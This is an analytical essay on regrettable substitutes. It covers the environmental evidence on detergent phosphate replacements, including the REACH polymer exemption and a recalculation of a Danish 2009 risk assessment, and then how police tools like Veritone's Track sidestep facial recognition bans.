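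Phosphate limits are a poor explanation for this pollution. According to figures collected by Floyd and colleagues, household detergents in Western Europe used 7,000 tons of EDTA a year in 1987–88 but only 1,800 tons in 2003. Industrial and institutional cleaning use rose from 8,500 to 11,600 tons, so the total fell slightly, from 15,500 to 13,400 tons. In Germany's River Ruhr, EDTA fell from 33.5 micrograms per liter in 1986 to 10.5 in 1993, while zeolites were taking over the laundry market. A voluntary German agreement to reduce EDTA dates from 1991, when the level had already fallen to 18.5.

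The record for NTA is more mixed. Household detergents across Europe contained under 1,000 tons of it a year by the early 2000s. Swiss manufacturers do seem to have turned to NTA after the country stopped using phosphate detergents in 1986, even if the European total hardly changed. Sewage entering the Zurich plant contained 60 to 450 micrograms of NTA per liter in 1984 and 330 to 1,490 in 1987. Concentrations in the treated water rose far less, from 3–30 to 5–50 micrograms per liter, because bacteria break NTA down. Even the highest reading in treated water is an eighth of Canada's later limit for drinking water. These ranges come from a single plant and were reported by two sources, so they show the direction of the change better than its size.

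European governments disagreed about whether to avoid NTA or EDTA. France prohibited NTA in household detergents, and British manufacturers voluntarily agreed not to use it. Despite NTA's link to cancer in rodents at high doses, the German authorities recommended it as an alternative to EDTA because it breaks down, whereas EDTA persists.

### Phosphonates and a doubtful water-flea test

Phosphonates are sequestering agents that also stop traces of metal from spoiling the bleach. They contain phosphorus, but detergents need very little of them, usually less than 1%. They break down slowly, with an estimated half-life of more than a year in river water. Sewage treatment plants remove 50% to 90% of them, mostly by moving them into the sludge, the solid waste left over from treatment.

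The concern is about HEDP, the phosphonate that detergent makers use most. One long-term test found no effect on water fleas at 0.1 milligrams per liter. Risk assessors divide such a result by a safety factor, as they did for NTA in drinking water, to get a concentration they expect to do no harm. They then divide the predicted environmental concentration by that figure, and a risk quotient above 1 indicates possible risk. The highest predicted level of HEDP in rivers was 26 micrograms per liter, about a quarter of the level in the test, but the safety factor raised the quotient above 1.

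Both parts of that calculation were weak. International reviewers could not verify the water-flea test, and Floyd and colleagues found no measurements of HEDP in the environment. Industry planned to finish further tests by the end of 2006. In 2007 the Commission's scientific advisers still saw a potential risk to water and farm soil from the phosphonates in phosphate-free compact powders. In November 2008 they left that opinion unchanged because they had found no new information.

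Among the co-builders, the case for calling phosphonates a regrettable substitution is therefore the strongest, because zeolite detergents contained more of them than phosphate detergents did. But that case depends on a single doubtful test and a predicted concentration.

### Polycarboxylates in water and soil

Polycarboxylates also persist. HERA lists experiments in which Procter & Gamble labeled polyacrylic acid with radioactive carbon and measured how much of it bacteria turned into carbon dioxide. For the chain length most common in detergents, 6% had broken down after 106 days in river water with sediment, and the same share after 81 days in soil treated with sludge. Much shorter chains broke down more, reaching 58% after 135 days in river water with sediment.

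These experiments date from 1984 and 1985, just after phosphate-free zeolite powders went on sale, so at least one large manufacturer was studying how long the polymers lasted while the industry was adopting them. Polycarboxylates were therefore an unexamined substitute more for the public than for the industry. Companies own much of the original data behind the HERA report, and the earliest general reviews that it and the 2006 study draw on date from 1992 and 1993.

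Polycarboxylates are not very toxic. *Emissions of water-soluble polymers from household products to the environment* (Brunning, Sallach and Boxall, 2025) compiles test results for fish, algae and crustaceans, and every recorded effect occurred at concentrations above 1 milligram per liter. HERA estimates that people's skin contact with detergents exposes them to 4.4 micrograms of polyacrylic acid per kilogram of body weight a day. Rats swallowed about 250,000 times as much without harm.

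In 2006, Floyd and colleagues could find no monitoring data for detergent polycarboxylates in sewage, rivers or soil, only calculations. The calculated concentrations were about 3 milligrams per liter in raw sewage, 0.3 after full treatment and 0.03 in rivers. An American study had measured two similar polymers, from floor polish and ink, and found comparable levels in sewage. It also found more than 1 gram of polymer per kilogram of dry sludge.

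The sludge matters because treatment moves these polymers without destroying them. About half of the sewage sludge in the older EU countries went onto farmland. The American study suggested that only about 10% of the polymer in soil breaks down each year. If a farmer adds the same amount, *a*, every year and 90% of what is there survives to the next, the level in the soil rises toward

*a* + 0.9*a* + 0.81*a* + … = *a* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*a*.

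A soil test after one application would therefore show only a tenth of the eventual level. In the American study, the calculated eventual level for one polymer was 110 milligrams per kilogram of soil. In 2006 there was too little data on the effects on worms, plants and soil microbes to tell whether that much does any harm.

### The polymer exemption

Under REACH, the EU chemicals law that bases safety data requirements on tonnage, companies do not have to register polymers or supply data on them. They register only the monomers, the small molecules that link together to form a polymer. For polyacrylic acid, they supply data on acrylic acid, but those data are little help in predicting how long the polymer lasts in soil.

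Legislators left polymers out because there are so many of them and because they assumed that large molecules are mostly harmless, being too big to enter living cells. Brunning and colleagues point to evidence against treating this as a general rule. The usual cutoff is a molecular weight of 1,000, but experimenters have found polyethylene glycol, another common polymer, inside fish embryos at weights up to 4,000 and inside tadpoles at weights up to 8,000. The polyacrylic acid in detergents typically weighs about 4,500. These findings weaken the case for skipping the tests, though they don't show that polyacrylic acid enters cells or causes harm there.

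The exemption mattered in 2009, when the European Commission had to decide whether to require all the main organic ingredients of detergents to be biodegradable, as it already did for surfactants. It decided not to, reasoning that biodegradability is only a stand-in for safety and that the rule would ban several persistent ingredients known to be harmless. That argument is sound where safety data exist. The Commission could expect data on phosphonates soon, because companies selling 1,000 tons or more a year had to register them by December 2010. Sales of polycarboxylates were 80 times that amount, but no such deadline applied to the polymers themselves, and the Commission relied on a revised report from HERA, a voluntary industry program.

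The industry supplied data slowly and under pressure from the Commission's advisers. In 2007 those advisers said they could not confirm the long-term tests on aquatic life and lacked the information to set a safe level for soil. HERA's own report that year found a possible risk to soil from the acrylic–maleic polymer near points of release. In 2008 the advisers asked for better evidence on fish and soil microbes. BASF, a manufacturer, sent new soil results in January 2009 and said they brought the acrylic–maleic polymer's risk quotient below 1 everywhere. HERA's 2014 report on polyacrylic acid, published 31 years after phosphate-free zeolite powders came onto the market, added tests on soil microbes and put all its risk quotients below 1.

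Floyd and colleagues had proposed a more direct remedy in 2006, in which the Commission would agree with the industry on a set of data to publish for each detergent polymer. Another, much stricter recommendation was that nobody should encourage phosphate-free detergents until all their ingredients had been shown to pose no risk. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that phosphate detergents contained many of the same ingredients. The rule would have required proof that the replacement was safe, while the original, with its known effect on lakes, stayed on sale without such proof.

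When Brunning and colleagues published their study in January 2025, polymers were still exempt, and efforts to bring the more worrying ones into REACH had made limited progress.

### Who paid for the evidence

Most of what is known about detergent polymers comes from industry-funded work. HERA is an industry program. Industry also funded a 2020 study by DeLeo and colleagues in *Chemosphere*, which also estimated how much polycarboxylate reaches rivers. The study by Brunning and colleagues at the University of York is more independent, but Reckitt, which makes dishwasher detergents, funded it jointly with Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, and Reckitt staff commented on the manuscript.

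Brunning and colleagues did not need manufacturers' sales figures. They read the ingredient lists of 1,353 British cleaning and personal care products, found 339 polymers, and took the likely concentrations from patents. Multiplying the share of products containing a polymer by its concentration and by the amount of product people use gave the emission per person. They then estimated the concentration in rivers, assuming 200 liters of wastewater per person per day and tenfold dilution:

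river concentration = emission × (1 − fraction removed in treatment) ÷ (200 × 10).

For polycarboxylates the fraction removed could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. Half a gram per person per day would give about 230 micrograms per liter at the low end of removal and 5 at the high end. This uncertainty explains much of the width of their ranges in the following comparison, which is in micrograms per liter:

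| | Polyacrylic acid | Acrylic–maleic polymer |
|---|---|---|
| HERA's estimate for rivers | 43–110 | 35–49 |
| DeLeo and colleagues' estimate | 70–570 | 20–130 |
| Brunning and colleagues' estimate | 0.5–222 | 0.4–166 |
| Concentration expected to do no harm | 1,200 | 560 |
| Highest risk quotient from any estimate | 0.48 | 0.30 |

All three estimates are below the level of concern. For polyacrylic acid, the highest comes from an industry-funded study, which is some evidence that the industry did not play down how much of it reaches rivers. But the safe concentrations in the table come from HERA, as do the figures for removal in treatment that Brunning and colleagues used. Their work is a useful check on how much polymer goes down the drain, but it does not independently confirm how toxic the polymers are.

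The studies differ more in which ingredients they covered. HERA assessed the two main polycarboxylates and, by 2014, reported no remaining risk from polyacrylic acid. Brunning and colleagues looked at every ingredient on the labels and flagged other polymers. They found no data on the toxicity or environmental fate of styrene/acrylates copolymer, although Britons may wash up to 0.8 grams per person down the drain each day. They also flagged polyquaterniums, some of which harm fish, algae and crustaceans at well under 1 milligram per liter. Polyol ethoxylate esters were flagged too. One of these, polysorbate 20, had a predicted river concentration of up to 58 micrograms per liter, just under the 63 expected to do no harm. The river estimate assumed sewage treatment removes none of it, so the real level is probably lower.

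Few of these data gaps have much to do with phosphate. Hand and body washes account for 70% of the polyquaterniums and 86% of the polyol ethoxylate esters. Styrene/acrylates copolymer is chemically related to the polycarboxylates but, unlike them, doesn't dissolve in water. The exemption left regulators short of data on polymers in shampoo and soap as well as on those that helped replace phosphate. It would have done so even if no government had limited phosphate.

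## A Danish test of phosphate substitutes before a ban

Before the European Union limited phosphate in detergents, the Danish government wanted each country to decide for itself. Danish sewage works already removed phosphate efficiently, and officials said they lacked information on how the substitutes would affect the environment. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency funded a study of these effects by the consultancy DHI. The agency's *Assessment of the consequences of a possible ban on phosphates* (2009) examined the likely substitutes more than three years before the EU's laundry limit took effect. American officials had nothing comparable when use of the substitute NTA was spreading in 1970.

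DHI presented the work as a screening and an initial risk assessment, so it is fair to judge it as preliminary. Its calculations are simple enough to redo with different assumptions.

### Ranking the candidates

DHI first asked the Danish detergent trade association and three companies what would replace phosphate. Together they listed 15 substances, with a typical share of the product for 13 of them. The association thought the other two, NTA and EDTA, were possible substitutes, but the companies did not confirm using them in Denmark, so the Danish EPA's tables list no dose for either and every later step leaves them out.

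The next step was to estimate how much of each substance leaves a sewage treatment plant after one load of laundry:

amount leaving = dose of detergent × share of the substance × degradation factor.

The dose was 70 grams of powder. The degradation factor is the fraction of a substance that remains after treatment: 0.05 for substances that bacteria break down readily, 0.5 for those they break down slowly and 1 for persistent ones. A phosphate-free powder is 25% zeolite, which doesn't break down, so 70 × 0.25 × 1 = 17.5 grams leave the treatment plant. Sodium citrate makes up 7% of the powder and breaks down readily, so 70 × 0.07 × 0.05, or about 0.25 grams, leave.

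DHI then divided each amount by a toxicity factor to get a risk index. The toxicity factors come from a list that European ecolabel schemes use to compare detergent ingredients. Each is a concentration from laboratory tests on aquatic life, divided by a safety factor that is larger when there is less evidence. According to the European Commission's *Detergents Ingredients Database (DID-list) Part A* (2004), the zeolite tests found no effect at 175 milligrams per liter, and dividing by a safety factor of 50 gives a toxicity factor of 3.5. Zeolite's risk index is therefore 17.5 ÷ 3.5 = 5.0.

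An index of 5.0 means 5,000 liters of water per wash, the amount needed to dilute 17.5 grams of zeolite to 3.5 milligrams per liter. Ecolabel schemes make the same calculation for whole products and call the result the critical dilution volume, as the EU Ecolabel's *Detergents Ingredients Database Part B* (2023) sets out.

| Substance | Share of powder | Grams leaving per wash | Toxicity factor (mg/L) | Risk index |
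|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium silicate | 8% | 5.6 | 0.25 | 22.4 |
| Sodium bicarbonate | 30% | 3.2 | 0.25 | 12.8 |
| Sodium carbonate | 20% | 2.1 | 0.25 | 8.4 |
| Zeolite | 25% | 17.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Phosphonates | 0.5% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Iminodisuccinate (IDS) | 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Sodium citrate | 7% | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Polycarboxylates | 1% | 0.7 | 10.6 | 0.07 |

Sodium silicate, which softens water and protects the machine from corrosion, ranks worst mostly because of a lack of data, even though far less of it than zeolite leaves the plant. Its toxicity factor starts from a fairly high concentration, 250 milligrams per liter, but that figure comes from short-term tests, so the safety factor is 1,000. The index therefore ranks substances partly by how dangerous they are and partly by how little anyone has tested them. DHI used it to decide what to study next, and it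 is reasonable for that purpose.

### From an index to a risk quotient

Four substances went on to the detailed stage: silicate, zeolite, phosphonates and IDS, a newer builder that breaks down easily. DHI worked out a concentration of each that was expected to do no harm. The lowest toxicity value for silicate in the Danish EPA data was 216 milligrams per liter, for water fleas, and dividing that by 1,000 gave 0.216 milligrams per liter.

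DHI used two models to predict the concentrations in the environment. EUSES, a standard European tool, gave a figure for sea water ten times lower than its figure for fresh water near a sewage outlet. The other model, ECO Lab, simulated currents and treatment plants in the Little Belt, a strait between the Danish mainland and the island of Funen.

For ECO Lab, DHI assumed that each person uses 200 liters of water and does a quarter of a wash per day. The silicate concentration in sewage was then 70 × 0.08 × 0.25 ÷ 200 = 0.007 grams per liter, or 7 milligrams. The average concentration near the outlets was about 1.9% of that, or 0.13 milligrams per liter, so the risk quotient was 0.13 ÷ 0.216, or about 0.61.

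The table below gives the published quotients for long-term exposure. The last column gives quotients recalculated from the Danish EPA's freshwater figures, which DHI did not use for this purpose.

| Substance | Concentration expected to do no harm (mg/L) | Published quotient, ECO Lab | Published quotient, EUSES sea water | Recalculated quotient, EUSES fresh water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium silicate | 0.216 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
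| Zeolite | 7 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Phosphonates | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| IDS | 2.28 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Every published quotient is below 1, and the highest for short-term exposure was 0.33. DHI concluded that a ban on phosphate in laundry detergent was unlikely to have toxic effects on aquatic life.

### Fresh water or sea water

With EUSES, DHI compared the sea-water concentration with the long-term threshold, and the fresh-water concentration with a short-term threshold that it assumed was ten times higher. The fresh-water concentration is also ten times higher than the sea-water one, so the published long-term and short-term quotients from this model are identical. For a fish living in a river below a sewage outlet, the relevant comparison is between the fresh-water concentration and the long-term threshold, which for silicate gives 0.51 ÷ 0.216, or about 2.4.

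Much Danish sewage may well end up in the sea, but Ovesen, Eskeland and Axelsson (2013) point out in *Revision of the harmonised Detergent Ingredient Database* that risk assessors can apply a stricter safety factor there, 10,000 instead of 1,000. That would cut silicate's threshold to 0.0216 milligrams per liter and bring the sea-water quotient to 2.4 as well. The ECO Lab result comes from a sea strait, so it doesn't settle the question for rivers. Sewage with 7 milligrams of silicate per liter needs about 32-fold dilution to fall below DHI's threshold, and a small river may not provide that much.

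Two further choices favored silicate. DHI had tests on fish and water fleas but none on algae, and it used a factor of 1,000 because it expected algae to tolerate silicate too. The ecolabel rules would require a factor of 5,000 when only two groups have been tested, which would raise even the ECO Lab quotient to about 3. DHI also left out silicate from dishwasher tablets, although it had ranked silicate as the worst substitute in tablets too. By its own estimates of household use, the tablets would add about a third to the silicate from laundry powder, which alone would raise the ECO Lab quotient from 0.61 to about 0.8.

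This doesn't mean that silicate is dangerous. HERA's *Alkali Silicates*, from the same industry-led program that assessed polycarboxylates, puts the harmless concentration at 7.5 milligrams per liter, measured as silica, which is about 35 times DHI's figure. HERA argues that silicates harm animals in laboratory tests mainly by making the water alkaline, an effect that natural waters largely neutralize, so it treated the average level in European rivers as safe. HERA's quotient near a sewage outlet is 0.23. Van Dokkum, Hulskotte and colleagues estimate that detergents and three other major uses add less than 2% to the dissolved silicate that rivers carry to the oceans.

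HERA's threshold is generous, since a natural average is a poor guide to how much silicate a particular stream can tolerate. Still, the chemistry supports HERA, and silicate is probably harmless at these levels. The Danish calculation only weakly supports that conclusion, because ordinary choices about the water and the safety factor move the result from well below 1 to well above it.

Phosphonates are borderline, with a fresh-water quotient of about 1. DHI's toxicity data for HEDP, the main phosphonate, include only a 48-hour test on water fleas. They omit the disputed long-term test that worried the European Commission's advisers, which found no effect at 0.1 milligrams per liter. Even with a safety factor of only 10, that test would have given a fresh-water quotient of 3.

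### A thousandfold slip

DHI's emissions table for EUSES appears to contain a unit error that makes all four entries about a thousand times too small. It lists 12 metric tons of zeolite a year reaching treatment plants. But the table is based on 46,576 tons of detergent, and a quarter of that is about 11,600 tons, the figure in the Danish EPA chapter on sewage treatment.

The error does not seem to have affected the quotients. Diluting sewage that contains 7 milligrams of silicate per liter tenfold gives 0.7, which is close to the 0.51 from EUSES. Emissions a thousand times smaller would have given less than 0.001. The zeolite figure is odd, though, because EUSES gave almost the same concentration for zeolite as for silicate, even though the powder contains three times as much zeolite and DHI assumed that treatment removed neither. Scaling up from silicate gives about 1.6 milligrams of zeolite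 per liter and a quotient of 0.23, which is still well below 1.

DHI acknowledged a larger uncertainty about how much detergent Danes use. It estimated 51,751 tons of laundry powder a year, but according to the Danish EPA summary, other estimates ranged from 28,700 to 78,364 tons.

### Two substances that changed places

Polycarboxylates ranked tenth of the 11 laundry ingredients with an index, even though DHI assumed they did not break down at all. They ranked low because the powder contained little of them and their toxicity factor was the highest on the list (a higher factor means a lower index).

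Both of those numbers are open to question. In the Danish EPA recipes, DHI's typical phosphate-free powder contained 1% polycarboxylates and its phosphate powder contained 4%. By those recipes, a ban would have reduced polycarboxylate use, but the European recipes in the 2006 consultants' study had 3% or 4% in zeolite products. The EU Ecolabel's *Detergents Ingredients Database (DID-list) Part A* (2023) also gives much lower toxicity factors, 1.2 for polyacrylic acid and 0.58 for the acrylic–maleic polymer, compared with 10.6 before. With those factors and DHI's dose, the index rises from 0.07 to between 0.6 and 1.2, in fifth or sixth place, above IDS. For the acrylic–maleic polymer at 4% of the powder, it would be 4.8, about level with DHI's original figure for zeolite.

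If polycarboxylates had ranked higher, they would have gone on to the detailed stage and probably passed. For a powder containing 4% polycarboxylates, the ECO Lab method gives a concentration of about 0.07 milligrams per liter, roughly an eighth of HERA's safe concentration for the acrylic–maleic polymer.

Sodium bicarbonate and sodium carbonate ranked second and third, but DHI left them out of the detailed stage because both occur naturally in water and treatment plants neutralize carbonate. Later revisions of the list support this decision, which might otherwise look suspicious given how high the two ranked. The 2023 version raises the toxicity factor for carbonates from 0.25 to 10 and lowers the degradation factor, which brings both indexes down to about 0.1 or less.

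Ovesen and colleagues, who revised the list for the European Commission, stress that it is a tool for ranking ingredients, not for regulation. DHI used it only for ranking, but relied on that ranking to choose which substances to examine more closely.

### Harms outside the calculation

The assessment covered toxicity to aquatic life. DHI left out soil, saying the substitutes had no known effects on soil or sediment organisms. That was doubtful for polycarboxylates, which reach fields in sludge, because in 2007 HERA had reported a possible soil risk from one of them.

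Most of the zeolite ends up in sludge, but DHI's screening assumed that all 17.5 grams per wash left with the treated water, which overstates the exposure of fish. This assumption conflicts with DHI's own chapter on treatment plants, which cites pilot tests in which zeolite increased the suspended solids in sludge by up to 25% to 30% and made the sludge more than 40% harder to filter.

That chapter is useful, and a purely toxicological check would lack it. DHI estimated that a ban on phosphate in household detergents would remove 46% of the phosphorus entering treatment plants, saving about 50 million Danish kroner a year in chemicals and avoiding up to 24,000 tons of chemical sludge. Replacing the remaining phosphate powder with zeolite powder would add about 7,500 tons of zeolite. The balance looks favorable, but DHI could not estimate the cost of worse filtering and recommended experiments.

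The risk index also leaves out eutrophication, the reason for restricting phosphate. DHI did not calculate an index for phosphate, but the 2004 list has the necessary factors. For a powder with 20% phosphate, the index is 70 × 0.20 × 0.15 ÷ 1 = 2.1, less than half of zeolite's. The indices for all the builders in DHI's two typical powders add up to about 14 for the phosphate powder and 37 for the phosphate-free one, so the ban would look like a mistake on toxicity alone. HERA's *Sodium Tripolyphosphate (STPP)* (2003) likewise treats eutrophication separately from toxicity.

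The Danish test also leaves out harm to people. In DHI's recipes, carbonate rises from 8% to 20% of the powder and silicate from 3% to 8%. Both ingredients make a powder more alkaline, and alkalinity was the main safety worry about American carbonate detergents.

### When a ban changes the market

DHI based the assessment on phosphate-free powders already on sale and warned that a ban could change them. Three newer builders, IDS, MGDA and GLDA, were too expensive for wide use, but more demand might lower their prices. The ICIS trade article *Detergents shift to greener builders* (2009) quotes the German manufacturer BASF as saying that MGDA could completely replace phosphate in dishwasher detergents.

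DHI expected treatment plants to break down all three. But it had no toxicity tests of its own for MGDA or GLDA, and its index for MGDA assumed that MGDA made up just 1% of a laundry powder. If MGDA instead replaced phosphate as 45% of a 22-gram dishwasher tablet, its index would be 1.5 with the toxicity factor DHI used. With the 2023 factor it would be 0.05, so the newer builders now look better than DHI could have shown at the time.

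A calculation like DHI's needs a complete list of candidates, a known dose for each and a concentration below which each does no harm. Detergent makers could supply the list because relatively few substances soften water cheaply, though DHI depended on them to name every serious candidate. NTA shows how much a missing dose can matter. Its index would have been 4.1 with the 2004 factors, just below zeolite's, if it had made up 15% of the powder, the Canadian average in 1973.

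GLDA had a dose but no toxicity factor, so DHI left its index blank and put it at the bottom of the ranking. Under the ecolabel rules, a substance with no toxicity data gets a worst-case factor of 0.0001 if nobody can estimate its toxicity from a similar substance. That would have given GLDA an index of 875, far above silicate's, even with full credit for breaking down. By 2023 the list had a tested value for GLDA, which gives an index of less than 0.01.

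## Facial recognition bans and tracking without faces

Police mostly use facial recognition software to identify strangers by matching their faces against stored photographs. In May 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments from using it, as Security Informed reported, making San Francisco the first American city with such a ban. By January 2021 more than a dozen cities had one, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). There was still no federal law in June 2025, but Marketplace (2025) reported that at least a dozen states limited the technology.

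Supporters of the bans had two main objections to facial recognition. The first was that it made mistakes. Many studies had found the software less accurate on nonwhite faces, and officers who trusted it too much had arrested the wrong people. The second was that even software that made no mistakes would let the police follow anyone in public. The City of Berkeley (2019), proposing its own ban, treated the technology as a danger to civil liberties in itself.

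### What the bans prohibit

The San Francisco Administrative Code defines face recognition technology as an "automated or semi-automated process" that helps identify or verify a person "based on an individual's face." City departments may not obtain, keep or use it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors later amended the ban to cover only city-issued software and devices, and information that comes from the technology. The federally regulated airport and port are exempt. MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco’s ban on face recognition is only the start* pointed out that private companies are also exempt.

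Portland, Oregon, later defined face recognition more technically, as an automated search that works "by comparing the facial features of a probe image" with those in stored images. It also went further than San Francisco by banning private entities from using the technology in places of public accommodation, such as shops and hotels.

Both definitions depend on the face. Software that follows a red jacket and white sneakers from one camera to the next doesn't compare facial features, so neither ban covers it. Some laws refer to "biometric data" instead, but Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), says that term is far from clearly defined. It generally means characteristics that don't change, such as faces, fingerprints and gait. Clothing doesn't count, and it's unclear whether body size does.

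San Francisco's ordinance does regulate the alternatives to some extent, through a second and much wider category, "surveillance technology", which triggers oversight rather than a ban. Software that tracks people by their clothes would probably count. In its 2019 findings, the Board of Supervisors wrote that enforceable safeguards must exist before the city deploys any surveillance technology. But the San Francisco Administrative Code now has a route that lets officials use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before sending the board a policy for approval. They can then keep using it unless the board votes the policy down. This reverses the original order, so a substitute can be in daily use before anyone outside the department examines it.

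### How Track follows a person

The clearest example of such a substitute is Track, a product of the video-analysis company Veritone. As Veritone described it at its launch in October 2022, when it was named Tracker, the software finds every person in every frame, labels each one a "human-like object" and stores the detections. An investigator picks out a person of interest, and the software searches the stored detections for the ones that look most similar. The investigator reviews these, and the accepted matches form a timeline of where the person went. Computer scientists call this re-identification, which means finding the same person at other places and times without necessarily establishing who they are.

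Users can also search by attributes such as body size, gender, hair color and style, shoes, clothing and accessories, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025). The footage can come from police body cameras, drones, YouTube, or doorbell cameras and phones whose owners upload video when police ask for it.

Track had 400 customers at that point, including state and local police departments and universities. U.S. attorneys at the Department of Justice began using it in criminal investigations in August 2024. Government customers made up only 6% of Veritone's business, though the company called government its fastest-growing market.

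Veritone openly linked Track to the bans. Its chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that the idea behind Track was to help investigators "if we're not allowed to track people's faces." He said it works where the law rules out facial recognition and where faces are hidden. A year earlier, Government Technology had reported that Veritone designed Track partly to avoid a backlash against facial recognition. Jon Gacek, who ran the company's public-sector business, described Track as a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video, not a general surveillance system.

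The ACLU learned of Track from the magazine's reporters and objected to it. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst there, called it a "potentially authoritarian technology" and the first product to make broad tracking of particular people feasible at scale. Wessler objected that Track, unlike facial recognition, doesn't need footage in which faces are clearly visible, so police could search video that used to be of no interest to them. Wessler also doubted that clothing is as changeable as the legal distinction implies. Someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has much the same profile every day, and following that profile across many saved videos is, in Wessler's view, roughly equivalent to face recognition.

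Veritone was still selling Track in 2026. Its *Annual Report on Form 10-K*, from April, describes software that follows the body, the head and clothing across "recordings and feeds." In May 2025 Track worked only on recorded video, and Steelberg expected a live version in less than a year. "Feeds" could mean that the live version had arrived, but Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), a marketing brief from July, mentions only recorded video. It is therefore uncertain whether police can use Track live. The answer matters in Maine and Montana, whose laws rule out facial recognition on live video but may not cover a live search for a coat.

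### Whether the bans produced it

Re-identification is older than the bans. Queen Mary University of London traces Track's technology to Vision Semantics, a spin-off from the university that the computer scientist Sean Gong founded in 2007. Veritone acquired the company in August 2022 and launched Tracker two months later, more than three years after San Francisco's vote. The phosphate substitute NTA, by contrast, was on sale before the first phosphate limit.

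Steelberg's account is good evidence that restrictions on facial recognition influenced Track, but weaker evidence that it would not exist without them. Police everywhere have footage of people with their heads turned or their faces covered, and a tool that can use it would sell in cities without a ban. San Francisco's ban may not have created much need for a substitute, because police there had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

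There is also no confirmed case of a police department switching to Track because of a ban. Veritone had clients in California, where San Francisco and Oakland have near-complete bans, but MIT Technology Review could not establish whether anyone was using Track in a place that prohibits facial recognition. It did document that Veritone designed Track as a lawful alternative with such laws in mind and found many buyers.

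### Asking someone else to run the search

Police can also keep using the banned technology by having someone else operate it. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. Slashdot's *Police Found Ways to Use Facial Recognition Tech* quotes an example from a May 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. An officer in Leander, Texas, ran a search and sent the resulting photos to an officer in Austin, who replied, "That's him! Thank you very much." The man in the photos was later charged with aggravated assault.

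Here, the same kind of software, with the same errors, runs on another department's computer. The closest equivalent with detergents would be a household that buys its phosphate powder in the next state.

San Francisco's ban already covers information obtained from facial recognition, so an officer there who uses another agency's result appears to be breaking the rule. A broader definition of the technology would not prevent this, because the difficulty is detecting violations. Fortune (2025) reports that most police departments have no duty to disclose their use of facial recognition, that few keep records of it, and that some officers conceal it. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to the total.

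New Orleans, often mentioned alongside these cases, presents a different problem. The Washington Post (2025) reported in May that police had secretly monitored the city using a private network's facial recognition cameras. By then New Orleans had already reversed its ban, as had Virginia. A city that repeals a ban still has to oversee how its police use the technology, which is harder when a private operator runs the cameras.

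Vendors can also add facial recognition to ordinary camera footage later. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company Vidizmo was offering to do this with data exported from Flock Safety's cameras, which police use to read license plates. By 2024, the ACLU had counted at least 2,000 cities with Flock cameras, according to StateScoop (2024). A city that approves cameras for reading license plates may therefore be collecting footage that can later be used to identify faces.

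### Errors that nobody has published

Neither Veritone's launch announcement nor MIT Technology Review's report gives an error rate for Track, overall or for different groups of people. Veritone promised "unbiased insights" in the announcement. A company spokesperson later told the magazine that skin tone is one of the attributes the algorithm uses to tell people apart, although users can't search by it. Track's use of skin tone is a good reason to test whether it is less accurate for some groups, though it doesn't prove that it is.

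A made-up example shows how much the missing figures matter. Suppose that a day's footage from a train station shows 20,000 people, and the software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of them as resembling the suspect. The investigator then gets 20 strangers and, at best, one correct match. If the error rate for one group is five times higher, members of that group will appear among the false matches five times as often as their numbers would suggest. Errors also build up along a trail. If each link from one camera to the next has a 95% chance of being right, and the links are independent, the chance that a timeline with ten links is right throughout is

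0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Human review should catch some of these mistakes, but reviewers, like the software, have trouble telling apart two people in similar dark coats. Experience with facial recognition is also discouraging. Many departments bar officers from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition match, but Fortune reports that many officers do it anyway. At least seven innocent Americans have sued over wrongful arrests in which the technology played a role.

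These failures are known because researchers tested facial recognition and defendants challenged it. Steelberg said in 2025 that several ongoing cases included video evidence from Track but would not name the cases. Track is therefore, as far as the public knows, an unexamined substitute. It may be more or less accurate than facial recognition, and a city council deciding whether to allow it has no published accuracy figures to compare.

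### Whether an unnamed trail intrudes less

Veritone presents tracking without faces as the more ethical choice, because the software can follow people without revealing who they are. This argument has some merit. Track can't take a photograph of a protester and return a name, which is what many people fear most about facial recognition, and it doesn't need a database of millions of faces. A person can also end the trail by changing clothes, which wouldn't stop facial recognition. And the police often hold the footage lawfully already and could have an officer watch it all.

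However, police who track someone usually want to learn the person's name. A timeline that starts at a front door and ends at a workplace can reveal who someone is without any identification software. Veritone also sells Track in the same suite as IDentify, a facial recognition product that compares video with databases of booking photos. According to Intel's brief, Track "does not perform automated identification or enforcement," which is true of Track alone but not of the suite. Veritone's product page, *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*, also advertises insight into a person's "activities and associations," which can be very private even without a name attached.

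The amount of use matters too, as it did with detergent ingredients. One search for a coat probably intrudes less than one search for a face. But if coat searches are lawful everywhere, work on nearly all footage and need no one's approval, the police may run many more of them, and the total intrusion could be greater. Without records of how often departments use each tool, no one can tell which kind of search intrudes more in total.

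### When a rule names the wrong thing

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article about emerging technologies, gives a general account of how such gaps arise. Lawmakers often can't write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy, a term that is easier to define and check. The rule is misspecified when the proxy fails to serve the purpose. It can be overinclusive, prohibiting things the lawmakers had no reason to prohibit, or underinclusive, missing things they had reason to prohibit.

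One of the article's examples is a 1992 American law on home taping. Congress expected digital tape to take over and wanted buyers of digital recorders to pay royalties to the music industry. It wrote a detailed definition of a "digital musical recording" that left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the law didn't apply, because the Rio copied music only from hard drives. The judges recognized that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

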